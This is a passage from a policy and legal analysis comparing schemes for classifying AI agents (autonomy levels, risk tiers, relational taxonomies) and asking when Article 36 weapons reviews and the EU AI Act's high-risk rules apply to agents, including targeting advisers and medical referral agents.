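Both examples with high environmental agency score exactly at the threshold, so losing one point would change their type. Wissuchek and Zschech partly estimated some scores because the developers hadn't published enough information.

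None of the eight dimensions directly measures whether a person must approve an action, which is a bigger problem for governance. Once the depot's agent has an ordering tool, it could get the same scores whether or not the officer had to approve its orders. Human control can also raise the total score. Wissuchek and Zschech cite the option for a person to take over from Operator as evidence that Operator is "norm-aware", which earns it two points for cognitive agency. They designed the typology to compare what systems can do, and it doesn't include any governance reviews.

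*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises existing tests under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. The scheme would help an evaluator choose a test, but it does not make any test compulsory.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, come closer to a governance procedure. They distinguish agents along four axes: function, autonomy and human oversight, operating environment, and authority to act. From these they derive seven types:

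- autonomous agents
- coding assistants
- decision-support systems
- agents embedded in physical machines
- knowledge assistants
- tool-using agents
- transaction agents

The types overlap. The depot's agent uses tools, makes transactions and works autonomously, so it could go under three of them.

The type doesn't determine the risk tier. An assessor also chooses one of Feng's five levels and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and the number of people it could harm. The rules for the tier are:

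- Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at autonomy level 5
- Tier 2 (medium risk) if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5
- Tier 1 (low risk) if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5

Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can also lift a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

Liu and colleagues say that the average helps to separate low from medium risk. Under these rules it never does. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and an average of 1.5 is impossible unless some dimension scores at least 2, which already rules out Tier 1. Leaving aside the adjustments for autonomy level, the tier is simply the highest of the twelve scores:

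tier = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₁₂).

Assigning an agent the tier of its highest-risk property is defensible. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, and a safe user interface does not make up for an agent's ability to make irreversible payments. However, this rule puts many agents in the top tier. Of the seven examples Liu and colleagues work through, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code reaches Tier 2 because it retains information from the session and may have access to confidential code, although in their guide they expect such a tool to be in Tier 1. An organisation with dozens of Tier 3 agents would need some other way to decide which to check first.

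The scoring also depends heavily on the assessor, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Under their rubric, an agent that can fully execute transactions scores 3 for action authority. Yet their example transaction agent scores 1, the score for giving advice, and is in Tier 2. Their example decision-support agent is in Tier 3 because it may read regulated data. The agent that makes payments therefore gets lighter controls than the one that answers questions, although the rubric seems to put both in Tier 3.

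Under ARC as written, the change at the depot would lead to a reassessment, because Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Authority to execute transactions would move the agent to Tier 3, unless its stock data was sensitive enough to have put it there already.

ARC also recommends controls for each tier. Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 calls for third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval. These controls bind an organisation only if it adopts them, and a military lawyer can't use them to determine whether Article 36 applies.

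### The CSIS relational taxonomy

CSIS starts from three philosophical views of agency. On the internalist view, agency belongs to the system and comes from how its model turns inputs into actions. On the embodied view, it is inseparable from the system's interaction with its surroundings, as when a rover adjusts its path to the terrain. On the relational view, it emerges from an arrangement of technology, people and institutions.

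CSIS prefers the relational view for defence and proposes six topics that a taxonomy should cover. At the depot, after the agent starts placing orders, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer at the depot |
|---|---|
| Where does the system sit in the workflow? | It forecasts demand, chooses orders and places them |
| What can it start without approval? | Any order within its spending limit |
| Does it work with people, other agents or both? | With the supply officer |
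| Who is responsible when it acts? | Unclear, unless someone has assigned the duty |
| How do earlier choices about design and workflow shape its output? | A contractor's supplier data and a manager's spending limit affect every order |
| Which human routines does it disrupt? | The officer no longer reads each proposal |

The argument for classifying systems this way has roughly five steps:

1. Reviewers look for risk where their view of agency locates it: in the model, in the platform's surroundings or in the organisation.
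2. Armed forces will rarely use agentic systems in isolation. They will build them into staffs and command structures.
3. When such an arrangement fails, responsibility will lie with several parties, including designers, commanders and institutions.
4. A review of the model or the platform alone will therefore miss important causes.
5. So the government should classify agentic systems by their place in the workflow, their authority and their effect on the organisation.

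The claim about reviewers is plausible, but CSIS supports it with imagined cases rather than a study of reviewers at work. The prediction about command structures fits Maven and Agent Network well, but it fits the Harpy less well because the Harpy searches for targets alone. The claim about shared responsibility has better support, because the crew's actions and the bridge's design both contributed to the collision of the USS John S. McCain.

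These premises don't fully support the conclusion. They show that reviews should cover the organisation, but a military could extend its reviews this way without changing its existing classes. The Pentagon's senior review already covers doctrine and training. CSIS itself would keep benchmarks for models and certification for platforms as parts of a larger structure.

CSIS wants US agencies to define a simple schema, but the brief has no rule for turning answers to the six questions into a label. Two offices could therefore give identical answers and still choose different labels.

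CSIS connects classes of agent to test plans. Highly autonomous agents that use tools and interact with critical systems would need scenario tests, red teaming (in which testers try to make the system fail) and exercises involving the whole organisation. Advisory tools with low autonomy might need less. For both, evaluators would study the effect on the quality and speed of decisions. A tool that recommends targets is hard to place, because it only advises but the consequences are critical. CSIS doesn't specify which answers would call for a safety case or a legal review.

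A procurement officer might object that nobody can answer the six questions before buying the product. A headquarters might use an agent to draft plans, while a depot lets the same agent place orders. The vendor knows neither workflow, and the buyer may not have designed them yet, but the contract still has to include test requirements. Staufer and colleagues found a version of this problem with HubSpot's Breeze agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the businesses that deploy the agents can't inspect the underlying model.

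CSIS proposes that vendors supply "capability sheets" that match their products to agreed categories, while acquisition officers specify the workflow and the authority delegated to the agent. That works if the buyer has one use in mind. A general-purpose product would need to be classified in two stages. At purchase, the buyer could assign a provisional class based on what the product could do with every available permission. Each unit would then classify its own deployment before switching the agent on, and again if the permissions changed.

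The Pentagon's senior review already has two stages, though both concern a particular weapon. Fifty units using the same general-purpose agent might need fifty classifications, many made by people with little training in classification. The objection therefore rules out assigning a single, final class at purchase and means the relational approach takes more work, but it doesn't refute the approach.

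### Assessing functions and uses

Some researchers would rely much less on broad labels. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) deny that autonomous weapons are a class. They argue that people typically classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and that engineers can add autonomous functions to virtually any weapon. These functions range from uncontroversial ones, such as planning a robot's path, to deeply controversial ones, such as using facial recognition to identify human targets. A decision-support system may lead to many more civilian deaths without counting as an autonomous weapon.

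Autonomous weapons could still be a class. One of their own examples of an established kind of weapon, the heat-seeking missile, is named for how it finds a target. The definition in the Pentagon's directive also covers only one function, selecting and engaging targets, so automatic path planning alone doesn't trigger the senior review. Their point about omissions is stronger, because the directive leaves out an unarmed drone that finds tanks for a gun crew, no matter how bad it is at recognising them.

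Conn and colleagues propose a public database of autonomous functions that lists the uses, programming techniques and known risks of each. Developers would keep a longer and probably confidential record for each system, covering how the functions interact and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment. The sample entry for facial recognition separates three uses that a label such as "AI targeting" would not distinguish: a weapon that fires only at one authenticated person, a munition that looks for a particular person in a public place, and a system that targets everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses.

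The database would flag high risks, but no score or threshold would make a review compulsory. The record for the whole system is meant to reveal problems that linked parts could cause in combination, but this works only if someone treats those parts, such as the target-assigning agent and its missiles, as one system.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, make a similar case about the term "military AI". They survey systems ranging from drone swarms to office software and argue that criticisms of one often don't apply to another. They see few problems with the Pentagon's GAMECHANGER, which uses a language model mainly to search the department's own policies. A model that rewrote those policies would also be a language model for office work, but it could do more harm because it might replace a legal term with an everyday synonym that has a different legal meaning.

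The survey recommends naming the particular system and application. To save space, it largely leaves out the circumstances of use, though it says these usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible. A catalogue of system types would not have shown the change at the depot unless it also recorded permissions.

Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026, also focuses more on how an agent is used than on how it is labelled. Under the framework, organisations should weigh factors such as the domain, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can only read or also write, how reversible its actions are, and how much autonomy it has, then limit its powers and decide which actions need human approval. The framework is voluntary, and it recommends checkpoints and testing rather than assigning a particular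 legal review to each class of agent.

Officials who assess systems function by function still need classes, because any rule for deciding which systems need approval creates one. Function-by-function assessment is more useful once a system is under review, when evaluators have to decide what to test.

### One coding agent in three schemes

Consider a coding agent that edits files and runs commands in one company's confidential codebase. It can read text and images, it remembers only the current session, and it can't reach the company's live systems. By default it asks the user to approve each edit and command, but the user can turn on automatic approval and interrupt when necessary. Under the published definitions, reasonable classifications would be:

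| Scheme | Approval of each action | Automatic approval | Review that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, or level 2 if the user shares the work | Between levels 4 and 5 | An autonomy case, if the developer wants a certificate |
| Wissuchek and Zschech | Complex agent | Complex agent | None |
| Liu and colleagues (ARC) | Tier 2 | Tier 2 at autonomy level 4, or Tier 3 at level 5 | Closer monitoring and a kill switch in Tier 2; third-party validation and possibly board approval in Tier 3 |

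The typology gives the same answer in both columns because it doesn't score approval, but less relevant features can change its answer. The agent scores 6 for environmental agency, including two points for perception. If it could read only text, it would score 5 and become a "research agent", a type that supposedly can't act on its environment, even though the agent would still edit the same files.

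Automatic approval moves an agent higher on Feng's scale, but not clearly to any one level. The agent no longer waits for an approver, but the user can still do more than an observer, who can only read the logs and switch the agent off.

ARC inherits this ambiguity, which can affect the reviews a company needs. Experienced users of Claude Code often turn on automatic approval, so many companies will have to decide which level applies. A company that records its agent as level 4, because users can still interrupt it, would stay in Tier 2. Another company with the same agent and settings might record level 5 and then need third-party validation.

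## Legal review of weapons and of software that advises on their use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in "some or all circumstances". The article has no autonomy levels or risk tiers. The protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare", which is why lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers advisory software.

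### What the article requires

The protocol has more than 170 parties, and its duty to review new weapons applies in peacetime as well as in war. Many parties seem to neglect this duty. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews. The true number may be higher, because states usually keep their reviews secret.

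A standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser can carry out the review. Reviewers must know the relevant law and understand the technology well enough to interpret test results. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could always do this for complex AI.

The review starts when a state first studies the weapon. A light check is enough at that point, but the review becomes more demanding during development. A final check before the weapon enters service can be brief if the earlier ones went well. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review, whatever the seller or another government concluded.

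Reviewers first look for a specific ban, such as the one on biological weapons, and then apply general rules. The main ones come from international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that forces can't direct at military targets. Reviewers also apply any other international law that binds the state. For example, humanitarian law allows armed forces to gather information, but an AI system that watches everyone in a crowded city might violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

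It is less clear whether reviewers must also apply the Martens Clause, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent. Some lawyers treat it as a separate test, which would count heavily against weapons that choose human targets themselves. Buchan thinks state practice supports using the clause only to interpret other rules.

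Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse, and they can attach conditions to an approval. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse in rougher conditions. A reviewer could approve it with a checklist that keeps commanders from deploying it where it performs badly.

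### States outside the treaty

Israel and the United States are the only states known to carry out legal reviews of weapons without having joined the protocol, and neither accepts that it is obliged to do so. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare. The United States says that Article 36 doesn't reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

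*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) takes the opposite view, that the duty is arguably customary. The evidence gives this view little support. So many states have joined the treaty that there is little practice outside it to examine, and the two non-parties that do review weapons describe doing so as a choice.

Buchan suggests that a narrower duty to review weapons could follow from the obligation of all states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law, which they can hardly meet if they field weapons without checking them. This duty would require states to review a weapon only before fielding it, not from the first study, and only against humanitarian law.

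American reviews follow the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 2311.01, which requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the process in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Lawyers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it falls into a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider restrictions on its use. This review is separate from the senior review of autonomous weapons and applies to far more weapons.

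According to Buchan, the United States reviews "weapons or weapons systems" but not means or methods more generally. Classifying software that advises on targeting as a means of warfare therefore isn't enough to bring it under the US review policy. A 1979 Army definition limited weapon systems to components that directly injure or damage, which would exclude software that gives advice.

Such software may still get some legal scrutiny. McKee and Colclough note that Directive 5000.01 requires the department's information systems, as well as its weapons, to comply with applicable law. American lawyers also review specific operations, according to a 2012 US statement reproduced in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. But a lawyer who reviews one proposed strike sees the evidence for that target and probably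 doesn't see how often the software has been wrong about other targets.

### The narrow reading: only what causes harm

On the narrowest reading, Article 36 covers only things that kill, injure or cause damage. Lawyers widely define a weapon as an instrument for conducting attacks, and the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Many have also traditionally read "means and methods" as referring to weapons, where "means" is a weapon's design and "methods" is its expected use.

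According to CCDCOE, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a similar approach. It counts a cyber tool as a weapon if people use it, or designed or intend it, to hurt or kill someone or to damage or destroy something.

Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), recommend using experience with cyber weapons as a guide for AI. They reason that both are software and change quickly, and that states already have ways to decide which cyber tools need review. Tools capable of inflicting harm and destruction need review, but tools intended for situations short of armed conflict don't. Software that wasn't originally military needs review when a state acquires it for use in conflict.

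The comparison works less well for advice, because a target recommendation does nothing until a person accepts it, whereas malicious code that shuts down a power station does the damage itself. Vestner and Borgesano don't resolve the dispute over whether a tool that gives advice is "capable of inflicting harm". They do suggest extending to AI the "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews" that experts have proposed for cyber tools of uncertain status. A willing state could then review software that recommends targets without first deciding whether it was a weapon.

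The narrow reading is easy to apply, which matters when so few states conduct reviews at all. Its main weakness is that it makes the word "means" nearly redundant, since almost everything the reading covers is already a weapon.

### The broader reading: means of warfare

In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined "means" to cover equipment that isn't a weapon but does "have a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". A mine-clearing vehicle is one example.

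Buchan applies this definition to three Israeli systems. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. The argument has three steps:

1. Equipment is a means of warfare if it directly affects a force's ability to attack.
2. A system does this if it collects and processes information for targeting.
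3. All three systems do so, and are therefore means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions.

Buchan excludes systems that map terrain or help aircraft and ships navigate.

The problem is the word "direct". By Buchan's account, analysts examine Lavender's suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other staff decide when, where and how to attack. If Lavender's impact is still direct after these steps, the word seems to mean something closer to "important". But navigation is important too, because a bomber has to find its way to a target before it can attack. Even a terrain map becomes targeting information once a planner uses it to see what stands next to a target. Buchan's examples make more sense if the test is whether the software helps to choose whom or what to attack. That test is sensible, but it differs from McClelland's definition.

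Software can also come under Article 36 as an integral part of a weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it goes from identifying a rocket to intercepting it without interruption. The same reasoning would cover an agent that sends targets to a missile battery without anyone's approval. It would not cover Lavender, because people intervene between the identification of a target and the strike.

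Klonowska (2022) goes further and wants states to review all "technologies of warfare". The drafters deliberately left the terms open, Klonowska argues, so that states couldn't escape review by inventing a new kind of tool. States have since begun to review cyber tools, which can cause harm through a long chain of effects. Decision aids can affect military operations as much as a choice of weapon, so the review should cover them as well. Klonowska proposes four questions for deciding whether an item needs review:

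- Could the item or its intended use violate international law?
- Will it be integral to critical military decisions, such as targeting?
- Does it interpret or filter information, instead of just displaying it?
- Is it intended for use in the conduct of hostilities?

Software that recognises targets in live video passes the third question, but a camera that just shows the video does not. Klonowska gives the example of facial recognition software that misidentifies some women more often than other people. A force might run it alongside operations without harm to improve its accuracy, but would need to review it before relying on it to choose targets.

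The first question is somewhat circular, because a review is meant to find out whether the item could violate the law. It can still work as a quick screen before a full review.

A bigger problem with the argument is that states can review cyber tools, and so accept that a weapon can cause damage indirectly, without accepting that advice is a means of warfare. Klonowska quotes the Netherlands and Switzerland as saying in 2017 that what counts as a means, apart from weapons, "is up for debate". The argument is a good reason for states to review targeting software, but weaker evidence that the treaty already obliges them to.

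### Advice as part of a method of warfare

A method of warfare is a way of using weapons or means. Buchan uses the term for broad patterns, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks by drone swarms, not for the specific tactics and procedures that troops follow.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats some advisory software as a method of warfare. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes AI built into weapons as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a method. CCDCOE reports a similar view from the scholars Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who hold that cyber operations are a method of warfare but that code is not a means.

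Under this reading, the review covers how a force fights, so it can apply to software that harms nobody by itself. Using a machine to generate thousands of targets and approving them quickly could be a new method of warfare even if every bomb is an old model. A change in how people work with the software might also need review, even if the software stays the same.

It is hard to separate a method from a procedure. Whether an officer has twenty minutes or twenty seconds to check a target sounds like a procedure, which Buchan would leave out, but it could affect civilians more than the choice of model does. A method also depends on the force that uses the software. A ministry could review a targeting agent when buying it, but would have to review it again once a headquarters had decided how many people would check the results.

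### Three systems under each reading

| System | Only what causes harm | Means of warfare | Method of warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that recommends targets | No review, unless it is part of a weapon system | Review | Review if it changes how the force conducts attacks |
| Agent that plans fuel deliveries | No review | Probably no review | No review |
| General-purpose model bought for office work and later used in targeting | No review, unless it becomes part of a weapon system | Review once forces use it in targeting | Review if its use in targeting changes how the force conducts attacks |

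Whether an agent that recommends targets needs a legal review depends on how Article 36 is read. Even a required review might not prevent much harm. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could, in principle, meet the article's formal criteria. They attribute the main problem more to how Israel used the systems, particularly the speed and volume of targeting, than to their design.

Buchan proposes attaching conditions. Where's Daddy? leads attackers to people's homes, so a reviewer should warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate before each attack. Commanders should also consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. These conditions would be more useful if they set a minimum time for checking each target, because a commander in a hurry might consider a very brief check careful enough.

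**The fuel agent** probably needs no review. Its effect on offensive capability is about as indirect as that of a navigation system, even though an army can't attack without fuel. It plays no part in choosing targets, so it doesn't meet Klonowska's test. The answer would change if intelligence officers used the same route-planning software to predict where enemy fuel convoys would stop and attacked them there.

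**The office model** is the hardest to bring under review. When the force buys it, its expected use is drafting letters, which no reading covers. Vestner and Borgesano's rule for civilian software applies when a state acquires it for use in conflict, but the force already owns this model. The word "adoption" in Article 36 could fill this gap. Buchan says that surveillance software developed for the police needs review once the state determines that it has a military application, and the same could apply to an office model once the force decides to use it for targeting.

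But it is possible that nobody ever makes that decision. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, began as a tool for analysing video and, after operators experimented with it, was repurposed for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and think it can trigger a fresh review.

A force could require a lawyer's approval before anyone connects a general-purpose model to intelligence feeds or target lists. This wouldn't stop an officer from pasting a report into the office AI assistant and asking which building to strike, so the force would also need a rule against unapproved uses.

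### What states have settled

No public guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether Article 36 covers advisory systems. The ICRC comes closest, saying in its submission that the review requirement "applies" to AI that influences how forces use weapons. It says states "should" also review decision-making systems that affect the use of weapons, enable cyber operations or form part of detention operations. The change of verb suggests the ICRC may be more confident about the first group. Its views carry weight with governments but don't bind them.

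In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found it unclear how far the article covers decision-support systems, especially components such as critical software. They wrote that states and experts had yet to address the question systematically. The UN secretary-general's report from the same month, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarises governments' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it doesn't commit them to an answer.

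Governments have begun to share their national review practices, as officials did at a meeting Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that the exchange was voluntary and dealt mainly with autonomous weapons and AI-enabled capabilities. In April 2026 the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv. According to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from Harvard Law School's HLS PILAC programme, they were still exploring how reliance on AI affects compliance with the law and how reviews can work when developers update systems continually.

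Some states may already review advisory software in secret. Outsiders would have no way to tell, and other states couldn't follow the example.

### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods, and lawyers generally agree that a big enough change to an existing one makes it new. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Software that defends a force's own networks needs a new review if the force modifies it to also pursue attackers into their networks, but an AI-enabled drone doesn't need one if engineers only make it lighter to save fuel. Buchan adds that a state must repeat the review when its legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.

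National rules use similar words but set different thresholds for when a change to a weapon or system requires legal review. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of new or "materially modified" weapons, means and methods before they enter service. A 2016 British document that Buchan quotes calls for further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. In the US Army, a field modification invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

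The law on cyber weapons supports basing the threshold for a new review on effects. According to Vestner and Borgesano, the Tallinn Manual calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that do not change a tool's operational effects. A patch that fixes a menu would be minor, however many lines of code it altered. Vestner and Borgesano admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

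Cyber practice also offers a possible way to review software quickly. Forces often build a cyber tool to exploit one weakness in one target, and Germany says that they often develop the tool while planning the operation. The tool's legal review can then overlap with the precautions that commanders must take to protect civilians. Vestner and Borgesano recommend this approach for AI. It suits an agent that a force adapts for a single operation better than a general targeting model that dozens of units share. Each unit's lawyer would check the same model under time pressure, and few would have the technical help that Buchan considers necessary.

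McKee and Colclough discuss a case that lawyers and engineers considered at a May 2025 symposium, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The tyres prevent an autonomous weapon's sensors from recognising the tanks, so its operators need a software update, perhaps within hours. The update doesn't change the weapon's purpose, which might suggest that no new review is necessary.

An update could change a weapon's effects a great deal without changing its purpose. Suppose there are 10 disguised tanks and 500 civilian lorries in an area. Before the update, the weapon recognises 6 of the tanks and mistakes 1% of the lorries, or 5, for tanks. Afterwards it recognises 9 tanks but mistakes 4% of the lorries, or 20, some of which carry tyres. A reviewer who considered only the weapon's purpose would miss this change. Assessing its anticipated effects would require test results for lorries as well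 as tanks.

Those results may not exist. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), an interview about a doctoral thesis on decision-support systems, Klonowska says that forces usually can't test updated AI systems adequately and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can do the testing that its lawful use depends on. Without measuring an update's effects, no one can tell whether the change was material.

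Systems that keep learning after deployment make this worse, because they can change without anyone installing an update. Assaad and Dorsey conclude that one review before deployment is no longer enough and that states may need continuous or repeated reviews. An Australian guide from 2024 likewise extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Buchan rejects continuous review because the treaty requires a review only for something new. The two positions are closer than they look, because a state that reviews only material changes still has to monitor a learning system all the time to know when one has occurred.

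McKee and Colclough suggest that headquarters could review a base system once and let lawyers in the theatre of operations review later modifications. They also want the Army to define more strictly when retraining counts as a substantial modification. The first review could set limits, such as a maximum share of civilian vehicles that the weapon may misidentify in a standard test. Units could install updates that stayed within the limits and send the others to a lawyer.

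An accuracy test wouldn't catch every important change. If a unit gave an agent that recommends targets a tool for sending them straight to a missile battery, the agent's recommendations would be as accurate as before. But the agent would now be part of a weapon system, and even a lawyer who reads Article 36 narrowly should require a review.

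## Civil laws that depend on a system's part in a decision

Lawyers applying Article 36 have to decide whether software is a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. Whether a civil law applies more often depends on how much a system contributes to a decision about a person. EU and US rules use several phrases for the point at which a system goes from helping with a decision to making it, so the same system can pass that point under one law but not another.

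Suppose a company sells an agent to hospitals in Europe and the United States. It reads patients' records, recommends which patients should see a specialist and how urgently, and drafts the referral letters. At first a doctor reads each draft and sends it. Later the hospitals let the agent send the letters itself.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk class

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is normally the organisation that develops the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it. A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons:

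- It is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Many medical devices are in this group.
- Its purpose is on a list, known as Annex III, of specific uses in eight areas, such as employment, law enforcement, border control and essential services.

The list includes screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is on the list, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Software that scores loan applicants is on the list whether it refuses loans itself or advises a bank employee. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so adding it doesn't remove a system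 from the high-risk class.

A provider can still take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the deciding phrase. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the Commission says should be read narrowly:

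| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking the documents or labelling some "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed text | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
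| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

According to the Commission, the law's drafters deliberately chose the word "improve" over "review". If a doctor has already decided to refer a patient and dictated the reasons, an agent that tidies the letter improves finished work, but one that recommends a different specialist does not.

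The Commission also says that a system plays a decisive role if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The referral agent would therefore not qualify for the preparatory exception, even with a doctor reading every draft.

A listed system that profiles people can't qualify for the exception under any of the four conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Predicting which patients need a specialist probably counts as profiling, though grouping them by age doesn't necessarily. In the Commission's example, software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions could qualify for the exception as detecting patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

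A high-risk classification creates duties for both the provider and the deployer. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must run a quality management system and put the product through a conformity assessment. For most listed uses the provider does this assessment itself, but many medical devices need an outside body to do it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, and some private ones, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most listed systems.

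These duties do not apply yet. The amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

| Reason for being high-risk | Old start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product or safety component | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cite late technical standards as one cause. These standards are supposed to give providers a practical way to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the quality management standard had appeared that month and the rest were still in development.

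A system already in use before the law's start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether letting the referral agent send letters would count as a significant change, because it might add only one tool to the agent's list but would take the doctor out of the process.

Guidance on classification is late too. The law required it by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission didn't publish a draft until 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

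The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exclusion shouldn't apply to a referral module inside a larger medical product if the module could lose an urgent cancer referral, even if the supplier describes it as an efficiency feature.

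**Military use** is exempt from the Act only if the system is "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A purchasing agent built for the depot alone would be exempt. If the same company also sold it to civilian warehouses, the Act would cover the civilian version, though ordering spare parts isn't on the high-risk list. The Act therefore doesn't settle how to classify most of the hardest military cases.

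### Agents without a single purpose

A hospital might use one general-purpose agent to write letters for its finance office, rank applicants for nursing jobs and recommend referrals. Only the last two uses could count as high-risk, and the agent's developer may not know about either.

The European Commission treats an agent as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as useful for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes it. For example, an agent whose terms forbid medical use would still be high-risk if the company advertised it with a film of a doctor using it to triage patients.

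This partly answers Osmond and Jego's objection that nobody can foresee an agent's intermediate steps, because the provider only has to say which uses it excludes and act accordingly. However, the rule gives providers a strong reason to exclude everything on the list, whatever their customers are likely to do.

Suppose the provider clearly and consistently excludes medical use, but a hospital connects the agent to patient records anyway. Under Article 25, an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The hospital would then have to document and assess a system built on a model it may be unable to inspect.

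In such cases, the July amendment requires the original provider to supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the agent out of the high-risk class therefore also frees its provider from having to help the hospital. A separate rule requires component suppliers to agree in writing on the help they will give, but a company that has ruled out medical use has little reason to sign.

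Osmond and Jego argue that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds when a deployer takes an open model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They find no clear framework in the Act for deciding who is liable. Their argument seems overstated for this example, because an organisation that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if somebody else trained the model. The division is much less clear if a hospital buys a finished agent and switches on one extra permission.

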